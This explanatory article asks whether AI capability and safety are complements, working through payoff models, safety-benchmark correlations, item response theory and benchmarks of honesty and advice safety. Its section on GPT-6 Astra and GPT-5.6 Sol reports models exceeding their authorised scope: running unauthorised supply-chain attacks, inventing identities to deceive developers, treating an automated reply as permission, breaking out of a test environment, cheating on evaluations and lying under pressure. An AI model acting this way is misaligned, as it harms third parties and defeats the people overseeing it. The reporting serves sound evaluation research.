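# Inferring complementarity between AI capability and safety from their correlation across models

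## What does it mean for capability and safety to be complements?

An AI model's capability is how well it performs tasks such as writing software or answering scientific questions, and analysts usually summarise it as one score from many benchmarks. Its safety is how it behaves where harm is possible, for instance whether it deceives its users or works around restrictions to finish a job. A safety measure is a score for this behaviour, and safer models score higher. Economists call two things complements when more of one raises the return to the other or lowers its cost. Capability and safety scores often rise together across models, and some people in the field infer from this that the two are complements, so that progress in one will bring progress in the other.

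The idea is several years old. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capability separately, because they "are correlated in many ways". More recently, Jan Leike, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (the effort to make models act as people intend), reported in *Alignment is not solved* that automated audits found the company's models from September and November 2025 considerably better behaved than those from May, even though it was scaling up training throughout. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models are also more aligned, but argues that the improvement falls short of what their higher stakes require.

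Forecasts of risk depend on whether the inference holds. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, considers risk "very elastic to how much people try" and thinks that political will and heavy investment in safety could lower existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. If capability work makes safety cheaper or more profitable, a forecaster can expect some of that effort even without political will. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that this has been happening, because competition to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. A regulator who accepts this argument can require less of developers.

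GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* illustrates the opposite worry. Even if a breakthrough makes alignment take few resources and every company learns of it, the systems that companies deploy a few years later may be just as risky as before. This could happen, for example, because a developer in a close race uses the freed resources to improve performance.

A safety score also differs from a measure of risk, because a model can be better aligned than its predecessors and still pose more risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, but put its overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". To cause harm, a model must attempt something harmful and succeed. Better alignment makes the attempt less likely, while greater capability makes success more likely.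 A model that attempts harm half as often but succeeds three times as often causes 1.5 times as much harm.

### The two-by-two table

Laursen and Mahnke (2001), in a study of personnel practices, take their definition from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts: two activities are complements if doing more of one increases the returns to doing more of the other. The smallest case has two levels of each activity. Write 0 for low and 1 for high, and let f(safety, capability) be a developer's payoff. Safety and capability are complements when

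f(1,1) − f(0,1) > f(1,0) − f(0,0)

The left side is the gain from adding safety to a highly capable model, and the right side is the gain from adding it to a weak one. For example, a model that can run a firm's accounts unattended is worth much more if the firm can trust it, but trustworthiness adds little value to a chatbot that struggles with simple arithmetic.

| Complements | Low safety | High safety | Gain from safety |
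|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| High capability | 20 | 30 | 10 |

If customers pay the same premium for a safe model whatever else it can do, the two properties do not interact.

| No interaction | Low safety | High safety | Gain from safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| High capability | 20 | 24 | 4 |

Now suppose safety means an added filter against dangerous requests. The filter helps a weak model a lot, because the model misses most of these requests, but it is largely redundant for a strong model that already recognises them.

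| Substitutes | Low safety | High safety | Gain from safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| High capability | 20 | 22 | 2 |

Mathematicians call these payoff functions supermodular, additive and submodular. Rearranging the inequality shows that if capability raises the gain from safety, then safety raises the gain from capability by the same amount. In the table of complements, capability adds 18 to the payoff from a safe model and 10 to the payoff from an unsafe one.

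All three tables have their largest payoff in the bottom right corner, so capability and safety are not in conflict even when they are substitutes in this sense. Developers behave differently across the three cases only when safety has a cost. At a cost of 5, the developer of a capable model buys safety under complements but not in the other two cases. At a cost of 12, nobody buys it even under complements, and at a cost of 3, everybody buys it under no interaction. Whether developers will invest in safety unprompted therefore depends on how much they gain from it at their own level of capability, while complementarity means only that this gain grows with capability.

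The answer also depends on whose payoff the table records. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes a developer who shares the preferences of safety advocates but is short of time from one who acts under pressure from regulators, staff or the public. The developer under pressure will choose whatever measures satisfy those groups, which may not be the measures that reduce risk most. In a table of that developer's payoffs, capability and the appearance of safety might be strong complements.

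### Training, products and research

Capability and safety can be complements in training, meaning that making a model more capable makes it easier to make safe, or that making it safer makes it easier to make capable. One reason to expect this is that good behaviour is partly a skill. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) classes safety and alignment as AI capabilities, whether they consist in preventing harm or in following human intent, though it denies that AI safety will be solved on its own. Leike adds that simple interventions steer models very effectively. After Anthropic added some targeted training data, a family of behaviours that included blackmail fell to essentially zero, beginning with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is good evidence that this kind of safety was easy to achieve in those models, but it doesn't show whether it had become easier because the models were more capable, as complementarity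 requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* anticipates the opposite, that stronger models will require more planning and coordination to safeguard.

Buyers may value having capability and safety together even if engineers find that each makes the other harder to supply. People who buy fast cars want good brakes, although higher speeds make good brakes harder to build. Rinehart's argument about competition also concerns value, specifically what developers gain from alignment. If he is right, developers have a motive to pay for safety, but that motive doesn't make safety cheaper to produce.

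In research, the claim is that capable models help people do safety work. Leike reports that Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code and does most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep access to such tools.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* used a language model with a written rubric to judge how much AI safety research from 2019 to 2025 depended on frontier models, meaning those among the most capable of their time. The language model could score 477 of the 521 papers and posts it was given. It judged that 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model to establish their central result, that stronger models materially helped another 157 (32.9%), and that the remaining 307 used either no model or one behind the frontier. Among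 the most cited work, 7.3% needed a frontier model. Stronger models helped most of the work on evaluations, but none of the 43 theoretical papers used a frontier model.

These labels are rough. Human labels for ten papers matched the language model's exactly on five and differed by one level on the other five. The dataset also leaves out unpublished work inside the frontier companies, which probably depends most on the best models. The count still reasonably supports the claim that capability often helps safety research but is seldom required for it. It is not evidence about whether a more capable model behaves better or whether customers will pay for good behaviour.

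### The safety tax and a production function

A safety tax is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model safer. The researcher Paul Christiano used the term for the extra cost of deploying an aligned system in place of an equivalent unaligned one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built it into a model of developers who race to produce a dangerous technology. Each developer buys computing power and divides it, with y units going to performance and x to safety. In slightly simplified notation, performance p and safety s are

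p = B · y^β

s = A · x^α · p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves performance and safety. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or a probability of 80%. θ (theta) determines how performance affects the amount of compute that safety requires.

If A and B are 1 and α and β are ½, output grows with the square root of compute. When a developer keeps safety compute at 16 units and raises performance compute from 4 units to 16, p rises from 2 to 4.

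| θ | Odds of safety at p = 2 | Odds of safety at p = 4 | Safety compute needed at p = 4 to keep the first odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 64 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| −1 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

When θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety, and the developer must quadruple its safety spending to restore them. Capability and safety are then substitutes in production. When θ = 0, performance doesn't affect how much safety spending is needed, but the developer still faces a tradeoff because compute used for safety can't be used for performance. When θ = −1, capability and safety are complements in the technology of training: if performance doubles, the developer can keep the same odds of safety with a quarter of its earlier spending.

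To illustrate a low or negative θ, Jensen and colleagues point to autonomous vehicles, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. Strictly, this is complementarity in the value of the product, since buyers' refusal to purchase a dangerous car does not make a safe one cheaper to engineer. They also observe that allowing a self-driving mode on city streets as well as highways raises performance and makes the same level of safety more costly, so autonomous vehicles can illustrate either sign of θ.

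Measuring θ is harder than defining it, partly because the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. If θ = −1 and safety compute rises from 4 units to 16, the odds go from 4 to 8 at p = 2 and from 8 to 16 at p = 4, so the gain is twice as large at the higher performance. In probabilities, the same gains are 8.9 percentage points at p = 2 and 5.2 at p = 4, which is the pattern of substitutes. On either scale, though, reaching a given level of safety takes less compute at the higher performance. Since there is no single correct scale for benchmark percentages, the claim that capability reduces the compute needed for safety is easier to make precise than the claim that it raises the return to safety.

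θ could also change as models improve, and might be negative for today's models but positive for later ones. Leike says alignment work is currently "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. He expects that many current methods will no longer work the same way once people can't do this.

By the same formula, if a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, the odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When α and β are equal, a larger budget raises these odds whenever θ is below 1. So for any θ between 0 and 1, a larger overall budget produces a safer system even though performance makes safety more expensive. Jensen and colleagues solved the race numerically for many parameter values and found that, when developers are identical, raising the price of compute improves safety only if θ exceeds α/β. A regulator who knew that capability and safety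 were substitutes would therefore still not know whether to make compute more expensive.

### What a correlation describes

A correlation across models summarises how capability and safety scores vary together in a list of models. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when models that score above average on capability also tend to score above average on safety. Complementarity instead concerns how the cost or value of safety would change if someone raised a model's capability and left everything else alone, which may never have been done.

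Capability and safety can be positively correlated across models even when raising capability alone makes a model less safe. Let θ be ½ and keep the other values as before. A small developer spends 4 units on performance and 4 on safety, which gives p = 2 and odds of about 1.4. A large developer spends 16 on each, which gives p = 4 and odds of 2, so the more capable model is also safer. But if the small developer raises its performance to 4 without spending more on safety, its odds fall from 1.4 to 1. The correlation between the two original models is positive because the large developer could afford more of both.

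Greater capability can cause more spending on safety without making safety cheaper to produce. Redwood Research notes that if extra progress is worth less and less to a developer as it gets ahead, a more powerful developer will spend more on safety, much as a richer household spends more on both food and insurance. A correlation can therefore reveal complementarity only under further conditions on how developers choose. Economists who study firms know this kind of difficulty well, and Klein (2007) remarks in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities* that when practices occur in clusters, it is hard to estimate the marginal impact of each. Experiments that change one property and measure the other avoid some of the difficulty.

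Leike mentions one such change in passing. He writes that the ease with which Anthropic improves its models' behaviour also means that a malicious version of Claude, just as smart and just as able to act on its own, would be pretty easy to make. Anthropic has not released such a model, so it does not affect the correlation across released models.

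## What correlations have been found across models?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure how safety benchmarks correlate with capability. The title means passing off an improvement in capability as progress on safety. They compared scores on each safety benchmark with a general measure of capability across a few dozen language models. They took a strong positive correlation as a sign that the benchmark really measured capability. People who believe that capability and safety are complements interpret such correlations much more hopefully.

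### How to turn test scores into a correlation

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, which follow instructions and hold conversations, and 27 base models, which only continue text. They analysed the two groups separately. Each model had scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medical exam questions, common sense and general knowledge.

They first put the benchmarks on a common scale. For each one, they subtracted the average score across models and divided by the standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores would not count for more than a test with bunched ones. They then combined the twelve standardised scores, z₁ to z₁₂, into one number:

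capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Principal component analysis chooses the weights, w₁ to w₁₂, that make the combined score vary as much as possible across models, provided that their squares add up to 1. If scores on all the benchmarks rise and fall together, the weights are similar and the capability score behaves much like an average. Among the chat models whose scores the paper lists, Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored lowest at −7.56 and Mixtral 8x22B Instruct highest at 4.85.

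This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results among chat models and 78.3% among base models. The figure for chat models is about what one would expect from the correlations between benchmarks. If every pair of the twelve benchmarks correlated at r, the first component would explain (1 + 11r)/12 of the variation, and the study's average correlation of 0.675 gives 70%.

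Ren and colleagues scored every safety measure so that higher meant safer, for example by replacing the share of attacks that succeeded with the share that failed. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two scores and ignores the distances between them. Suppose five models come first to fifth on capability and second, first, fourth, third and fifth on safety. Four of the models differ by one rank between the two scores, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Because only the order matters, a safety benchmark can have a sizeable correlation with capability even when the safest and least safe models score almost the same on it.

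They also correlated each safety measure with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. They had published figures or estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. They calculated the estimates by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six.

As an example of a strong correlation, they cite the one between scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, which is about 0.82. They treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

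### Correlations from 0.89 to −0.88

The table gives a selection of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a model acting as judge prefers | 0.79 | 0.80 |
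| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, three methods | Refuses harmful requests despite attempts to get round its training | −0.28 to −0.43 | −0.09 to −0.23 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventures | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 | −0.67 |
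| WMDP, three subjects | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 | −0.83 to −0.91 |

Among the language benchmarks, QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension, correlates most strongly with capability, at 0.89. It counts as a safety benchmark because researchers use it in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models that know more than their supervisors. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions used for the same purpose, correlates at 0.78. As expected, more capable models do better on reading and science. Including these tests in a survey of safety benchmarks therefore makes the overall relationship look more positive than it would if the survey covered only behaviour.

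The other strong positive correlations also come largely from tests that reward knowledge or skill. A model can recognise a moral consideration in ETHICS and still disregard it when it acts. Chatbot Arena voters prefer good answers, and stronger models give better ones. By contrast, MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensities, or what a model tends to do, and both correlate negatively with capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference between knowledge and propensity may explain the pattern, but warn against relying on it without measuring each benchmark.

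The result for sycophancy is important because the stronger models were more sycophantic. The correlation was almost the same among base models, at −0.66, so its cause was not specific to the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

The negative correlations for WMDP show that more capable models know more dangerous things. This matters for risk, but it isn't evidence that these models are more willing to use or share that knowledge. WMDP consists of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity whose answers could help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack. The safety score is reversed accuracy, so a model that answers fewer questions correctly counts as safer. Without this reversal, the correlations would run from 0.81 to 0.88, in line with other tests of knowledge.

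The jailbreak results are weaker evidence of a correlation than they appear. By a standard approximation, a rank correlation of −0.28 among 26 models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.61 to 0.13. Of the three jailbreak methods, only the one with a correlation of −0.43 has an interval that excludes zero, and only narrowly. The interval for sycophancy, −0.84 to −0.37, is well below zero. These intervals assume the models are independent, but several came from the same developers, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

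Benchmarks with the same label can also correlate with capability in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues' adversarial robustness category includes both jailbreaks and older tests that add typos or rephrase sentences to confuse a model. The older tests correlate with capability at 0.46 to 0.82. Their results for vision models differ even more. Accuracy on naturally occurring images that are hard to classify correlates at 0.98 with accuracy on ordinary images, while resistance to small, deliberately engineered changes to an image correlates at −0.42.

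The two halves of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, also differ in their correlation with capability. In one half, the question doesn't contain enough information to identify who did something, so an unbiased model should decline to guess. Scores on this half correlate with capability at −0.37. In the other half, the text supplies the answer, and the correlation is 0.77, presumably because the model mainly has to read carefully. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and its correlation with capability is strong or weak depending on the formula used to measure it.

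Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate strongly with capability and compute. They also rejected the idea that a more capable model is safer overall, because truthfulness and the potential for weaponisation can rise together.

### Whether safety is one property

A single correlation between capability and safety would be easiest to interpret if safety benchmarks mostly agreed with each other. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 192 chat models and eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The models in the study are much newer than those in *Safetywashing* and include DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

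Item response theory comes from educational testing. It treats each answer as the joint result of a trait of the test-taker and the properties of the question. The version in this study gives the probability that a model answers a question safely as

P(safe answer) = σ(a(t − b))

where t is the model's level on whatever the benchmark measures, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models above that difficulty from models below it. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If t is 1 and b is 0, a question with a = 1 gives a 73% chance of a safe answer, and a question with a = 3 gives 95%. For a model with t = −1, the chances are 27% and 5%. The second question therefore separates the two models much better.

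The researchers estimated t for every model on every benchmark, then used the 134 models with complete scores to look for a smaller number of underlying factors that could explain the results. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Ren and colleagues' single capability score explained 70.8% of the variation in twelve benchmarks. The two statistical methods differ, but the gap suggests that a single dimension accounts for much more of the variation in capability than in safety.

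Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their first factor refusal strictness. A model that refuses harmful requests in one benchmark usually refuses them in others. For example, results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. But strict models also refuse more of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, which are written to look harmful. A model can therefore raise its score on tests of harmful requests by refusing indiscriminately.

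They call another factor truthfulness. It consists mainly of TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, a further set of harmful requests, and has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). The remaining factor, contextual harm, combines a health benchmark with AdvBench, another test of harmful requests. It correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65 and may not be a separate factor, since one of the statistical criteria favoured only two. The researchers consider only the finding of at least two factors robust. Jiang (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studies when methods of this kind can distort claims about benchmarks, including when the set of models is small. The set of 134 models here is large for AI research, but it is small for a method that psychologists usually apply to thousands of people.

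Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not correlate their factors with a capability score, but it is possible to work out roughly what some of the correlations would be. On the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB), which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when the style of writing changes, models that do well tend to do badly on TruthfulQA. The correlation is −0.56. Suppose that TruthfulQA still correlates with capability at 0.81, as in the 2024 study. Three correlations among the same models constrain each other, and if x and y are the two known ones, the third must lie between

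xy − √((1 − x²)(1 − y²)) and xy + √((1 − x²)(1 − y²))

With x = 0.81 and y = −0.56, the correlation between AHB and capability must lie between −0.94 and 0.03. Any positive correlation would therefore be negligible, which fits the negative correlations for jailbreaks in 2024. This estimate is loose because the two studies used different models and scored TruthfulQA differently. One used multiple choice, and the other compared free answers with reference answers.

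Refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones may also depend on capability to different degrees. The research institute Ai2 used a related method, BenchMIRT, to analyse WildJailbreak, a benchmark with both harmful and harmless prompts. Performance on the harmful prompts was more closely associated with safety, while performance on the harmless prompts was more closely associated with general reasoning. A developer who averages the two results could therefore report a higher safety score for a more capable model that is only better at recognising harmless requests.

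### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

Newer safety tests often give models tools and a long task, then record whether they exceed their instructions. In September 2026, AISI published such a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, conducted before the model's release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it depends on, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The test was simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity.

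Astra is more capable than Sol at this kind of work. AISI also tested both on a simulated company network with strong defences, again with safeguards disabled. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra gained control of the network in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. So among these OpenAI models, greater skill at cyberattacks went with more unauthorised attacks.

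The size of the increase doesn't measure a change in propensity, though, because Sol may sometimes have tried to attack and failed. AISI found that Astra also engaged in the wider range of unauthorised attack activities more often, which makes a difference in propensity more plausible, but some of those activities take skill too.

Even the same runs can give different impressions of how safe Astra is. It often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A benchmark that rewarded models for consulting their users would rank Astra as the safest of the three. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally completed attacks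 on simulated internet targets.

OpenAI obtained the opposite result on a test of its own. In July 2026, its agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether models would exceed their authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without production safeguards, Sol went out of scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

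Both tests compared the same two models on broadly the same fault, but the more capable model did much worse on one and much better on the other. The tasks differed, and the version AISI tested before release may have differed from the one in OpenAI's announcement. AISI's result deserves somewhat more weight because OpenAI was testing its own product with a test it had designed. However, AISI says the main limitation of its test is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior. Neither test can establish how the two models compare in general.

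OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that, in realistic browsing and workplace tests, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions, such as making unapproved transactions or circumventing controls. Astra was also better at resisting prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that the testing company Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol, although Futurum did not find the outside testing reassuring overall. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as greatly superior for practical purposes, but expresses doubt that better scores prove deeper alignment in a model that often recognises when it is being tested.

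### The range of models and their developers

Most comparisons so far have come from lists of models by many developers, or from a pair by one developer. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) allows both kinds on the same test. It contains 400 requests for help, written as if from people whose options are severely restricted, for instance by statelessness, displacement or an abusive employer. The person never states the restriction, so the model must work it out and give advice the person can use. Advising a stateless person to go to the police, for example, could lead to their detention.

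A language model scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5. The score that the paper calls Capability measures whether the person could do what the model recommends. This is much narrower than general capability, so feasibility is a better name for it here. The harm score measures how safe the advice is to follow, with higher scores meaning safer advice. It covers physical dangers, such as injury or arrest, and social ones, such as punishment by a family or employer.

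| Weaker model | Stronger model | Change in feasibility | Change in harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | +1.42 | +0.49 |

In Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families, advice became much more feasible, with almost no change in its safety. OpenAI's models improved on both feasibility and safety. Most of their safety improvement concerned physical harm, where the score rose by 0.75, compared with 0.23 for social harm.

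Across all 15 models, however, feasibility and safety are closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.87 calculated from the published scores. Anyone who saw only this figure would expect Opus 4.8 to give noticeably safer advice than Sonnet 4.6. A straight line fitted to the 15 models rises by 0.47 points of safety for each point of feasibility, which predicts that Opus 4.8 would score about a third of a point higher on safety than Sonnet 4.6.

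Much of the correlation comes from four models that score badly on both measures: GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama and LFM2-24B. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.68. Among the eight models with the most feasible advice, it is 0.16. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop shows how much a correlation can depend on models that few people would consider for demanding work.

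The same judge gave both scores, which could inflate the agreement between them. The results also cover only one kind of advice, so stronger models may still be safer elsewhere. But the benchmark is a strong test of the idea that capability brings safety, because much of the harm comes from a model misjudging someone's situation, and one would expect greater competence to help with that.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes a similar effect of range in capability benchmarks. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that these figures depend heavily on which models were tested. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank models so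 far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose order is more likely to differ between tests. If safety benchmark scores improve even slightly over time, they will likewise tend to correlate with capability when the models span enough years.

In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. AISI's experts later needed several hours, rather than minutes, to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting round a model's safety rules) in a newer generation of models. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The most advanced models became far more capable over the same years. Protections that developers added probably explain much of the difference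 between the two findings, and the department notes that these protections still vary across companies.

Comparisons between models from different companies reflect other differences between the companies as well as differences in capability. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on its cybersecurity evaluations attempted to cheat, meaning it took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to complete the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The difference might equally come from the models' capabilities or from how each company trains its models.

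Statisticians can separate these influences by splitting the covariance between capability and safety (their correlation before standardisation) into two parts. The first is the average covariance among models from the same developer, and the second is the covariance between developers' average capability and average safety. If some developers do well on both and others on neither, the second part will be positive even when each developer's more capable models are no safer than its less capable ones.

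Someone choosing among all the models on the market can reasonably use the combined figure. If they want to avoid misconceptions, the more capable model will usually be a good choice. A company deciding whether to train a stronger model needs to know what happens within its own line of models, where the evidence on behaviour is limited and inconsistent. In HearsayBench, the safety of advice barely changed in two families and improved in a third. In the comparisons of Astra with Sol, the sign of the difference depended on whose test of unauthorised actions one used.

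## How much of the correlation comes from the tests themselves?

Some safety tests reward knowledge or skill as well as good behaviour, so capable models score higher on them even if they behave no better. Suppose that true safety and capability are unrelated across a group of models, and that each has a variance of 1. A test gives every model the score

safety score = 0.7 × capability + 0.3 × true safety

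The variance of this score is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so its correlation with capability is 0.7/√0.58, or about 0.92, while its correlation with true safety is only 0.39.

The first figure hardly changes if capability and true safety are related after all.

| True correlation between capability and safety | Correlation between capability and the test score |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.93 |
| −0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.92 |
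| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 |

With these weights, the score always correlates with capability at 0.90 or more. An analyst who finds a correlation of 0.92 can't tell from that number whether more capable models are safer, less safe or neither.

Psychologists use the term jangle fallacy for the belief that two measures capture different things because they have different names. Ren and colleagues think some areas of safety research have made this mistake, and their results allow a rough check. Their capability score explains 70.8% of the variation in twelve capability benchmarks, so a typical one correlates with the score at about √0.708, or 0.84. The ETHICS and TruthfulQA benchmarks correlate with it about as strongly, at 0.82 and 0.81.

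That does not prove overlap, because capability might really make models more ethical and truthful. Comparing a safety test with an ordinary version of the same task helps. AdvGLUE, one of the older robustness tests, alters tasks from GLUE, a standard language benchmark. AdvGLUE correlates with capability at 0.66, and the ordinary GLUE tasks correlate at 0.62, so the alterations evidently did little to change what the test measures.

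### The Brier score

The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, has an overlap with accuracy that one can work out exactly. For each answer, it takes the model's confidence, subtracts 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, and squares the result. Lower averages are better. Among answers that a model gives with confidence c, let a be the share that are right. The average squared error is then

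(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The second is the refinement term, which doesn't depend on confidence and shrinks as a model's accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%. Here are three invented models that each give all their answers with the same confidence.

| Model | Confidence | Share right | Calibration error | Refinement term | Brier score |
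|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 80% | 95% | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.07 |

Model C has the best Brier score and the worst calibration. The Brier score squares the gap between confidence and accuracy, so being 10 points off adds only 0.01, while raising accuracy from 60% to 90% removes 0.15. The root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap across all levels of confidence, so higher accuracy doesn't directly improve it.

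Ren and colleagues compared chat models' calibration with their accuracy on MMLU's general-knowledge questions. The correlation was 95.5% when they measured calibration with the Brier score and 20.1% when they used the root-mean-square error. For vision models, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%.

The Brier score is still a reasonable way to compare two calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy mostly stays the same. Ren and colleagues doubt that convention alone will limit researchers to such uses, because early work on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted towards measures that didn't. Ren and colleagues recommend building the control for capability into the benchmark.

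### When competence is safety

The overlap between capability and safety can also be real, because some safety failures are mistakes that greater competence prevents. A coding agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread an instruction does the same damage as one that deletes it knowingly. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, measure reliability in nines, so a system that succeeds 99% of the time has two and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. Each extra nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. If a more capable model adds a nine, its users are safer, and a safety score that left this out would understate the improvement.

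Someone worried only about accidents could therefore count much of the 0.7 × capability in the first example as safety. But someone worried about deception also needs to know what happens to the failures that aren't accidents. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures and dishonesty, and warns that larger models may become less honest. Lies can increase even as the total number of false answers falls. For example, a weak model might give 100 false answers, 90 from ignorance and 10 that contradict its own beliefs, while a stronger model gives 50, with 20 from ignorance and 30 that contradict its own beliefs.

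The mix of failures also affects forecasts. Once models are capable enough to avoid most mistakes, further capability gains have fewer left to prevent, so a correlation measured on error-prone models will exaggerate how much safer later models will get as they become more capable.

### Separating ability from propensity

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests models in a way that separates lies from ignorance. Each item concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, and several neutral prompts ask about it directly. If the model answers the neutral prompts consistently but contradicts those answers under pressure, its answer under pressure counts as a lie. The benchmark measures accuracy separately, by comparing the neutral answers with the truth.

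Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. In the earlier study by some of the same researchers, compute had a correlation of 0.83 with TruthfulQA, which developers have often treated as a test of honesty, so taking knowledge out of the score reversed the sign of the correlation.

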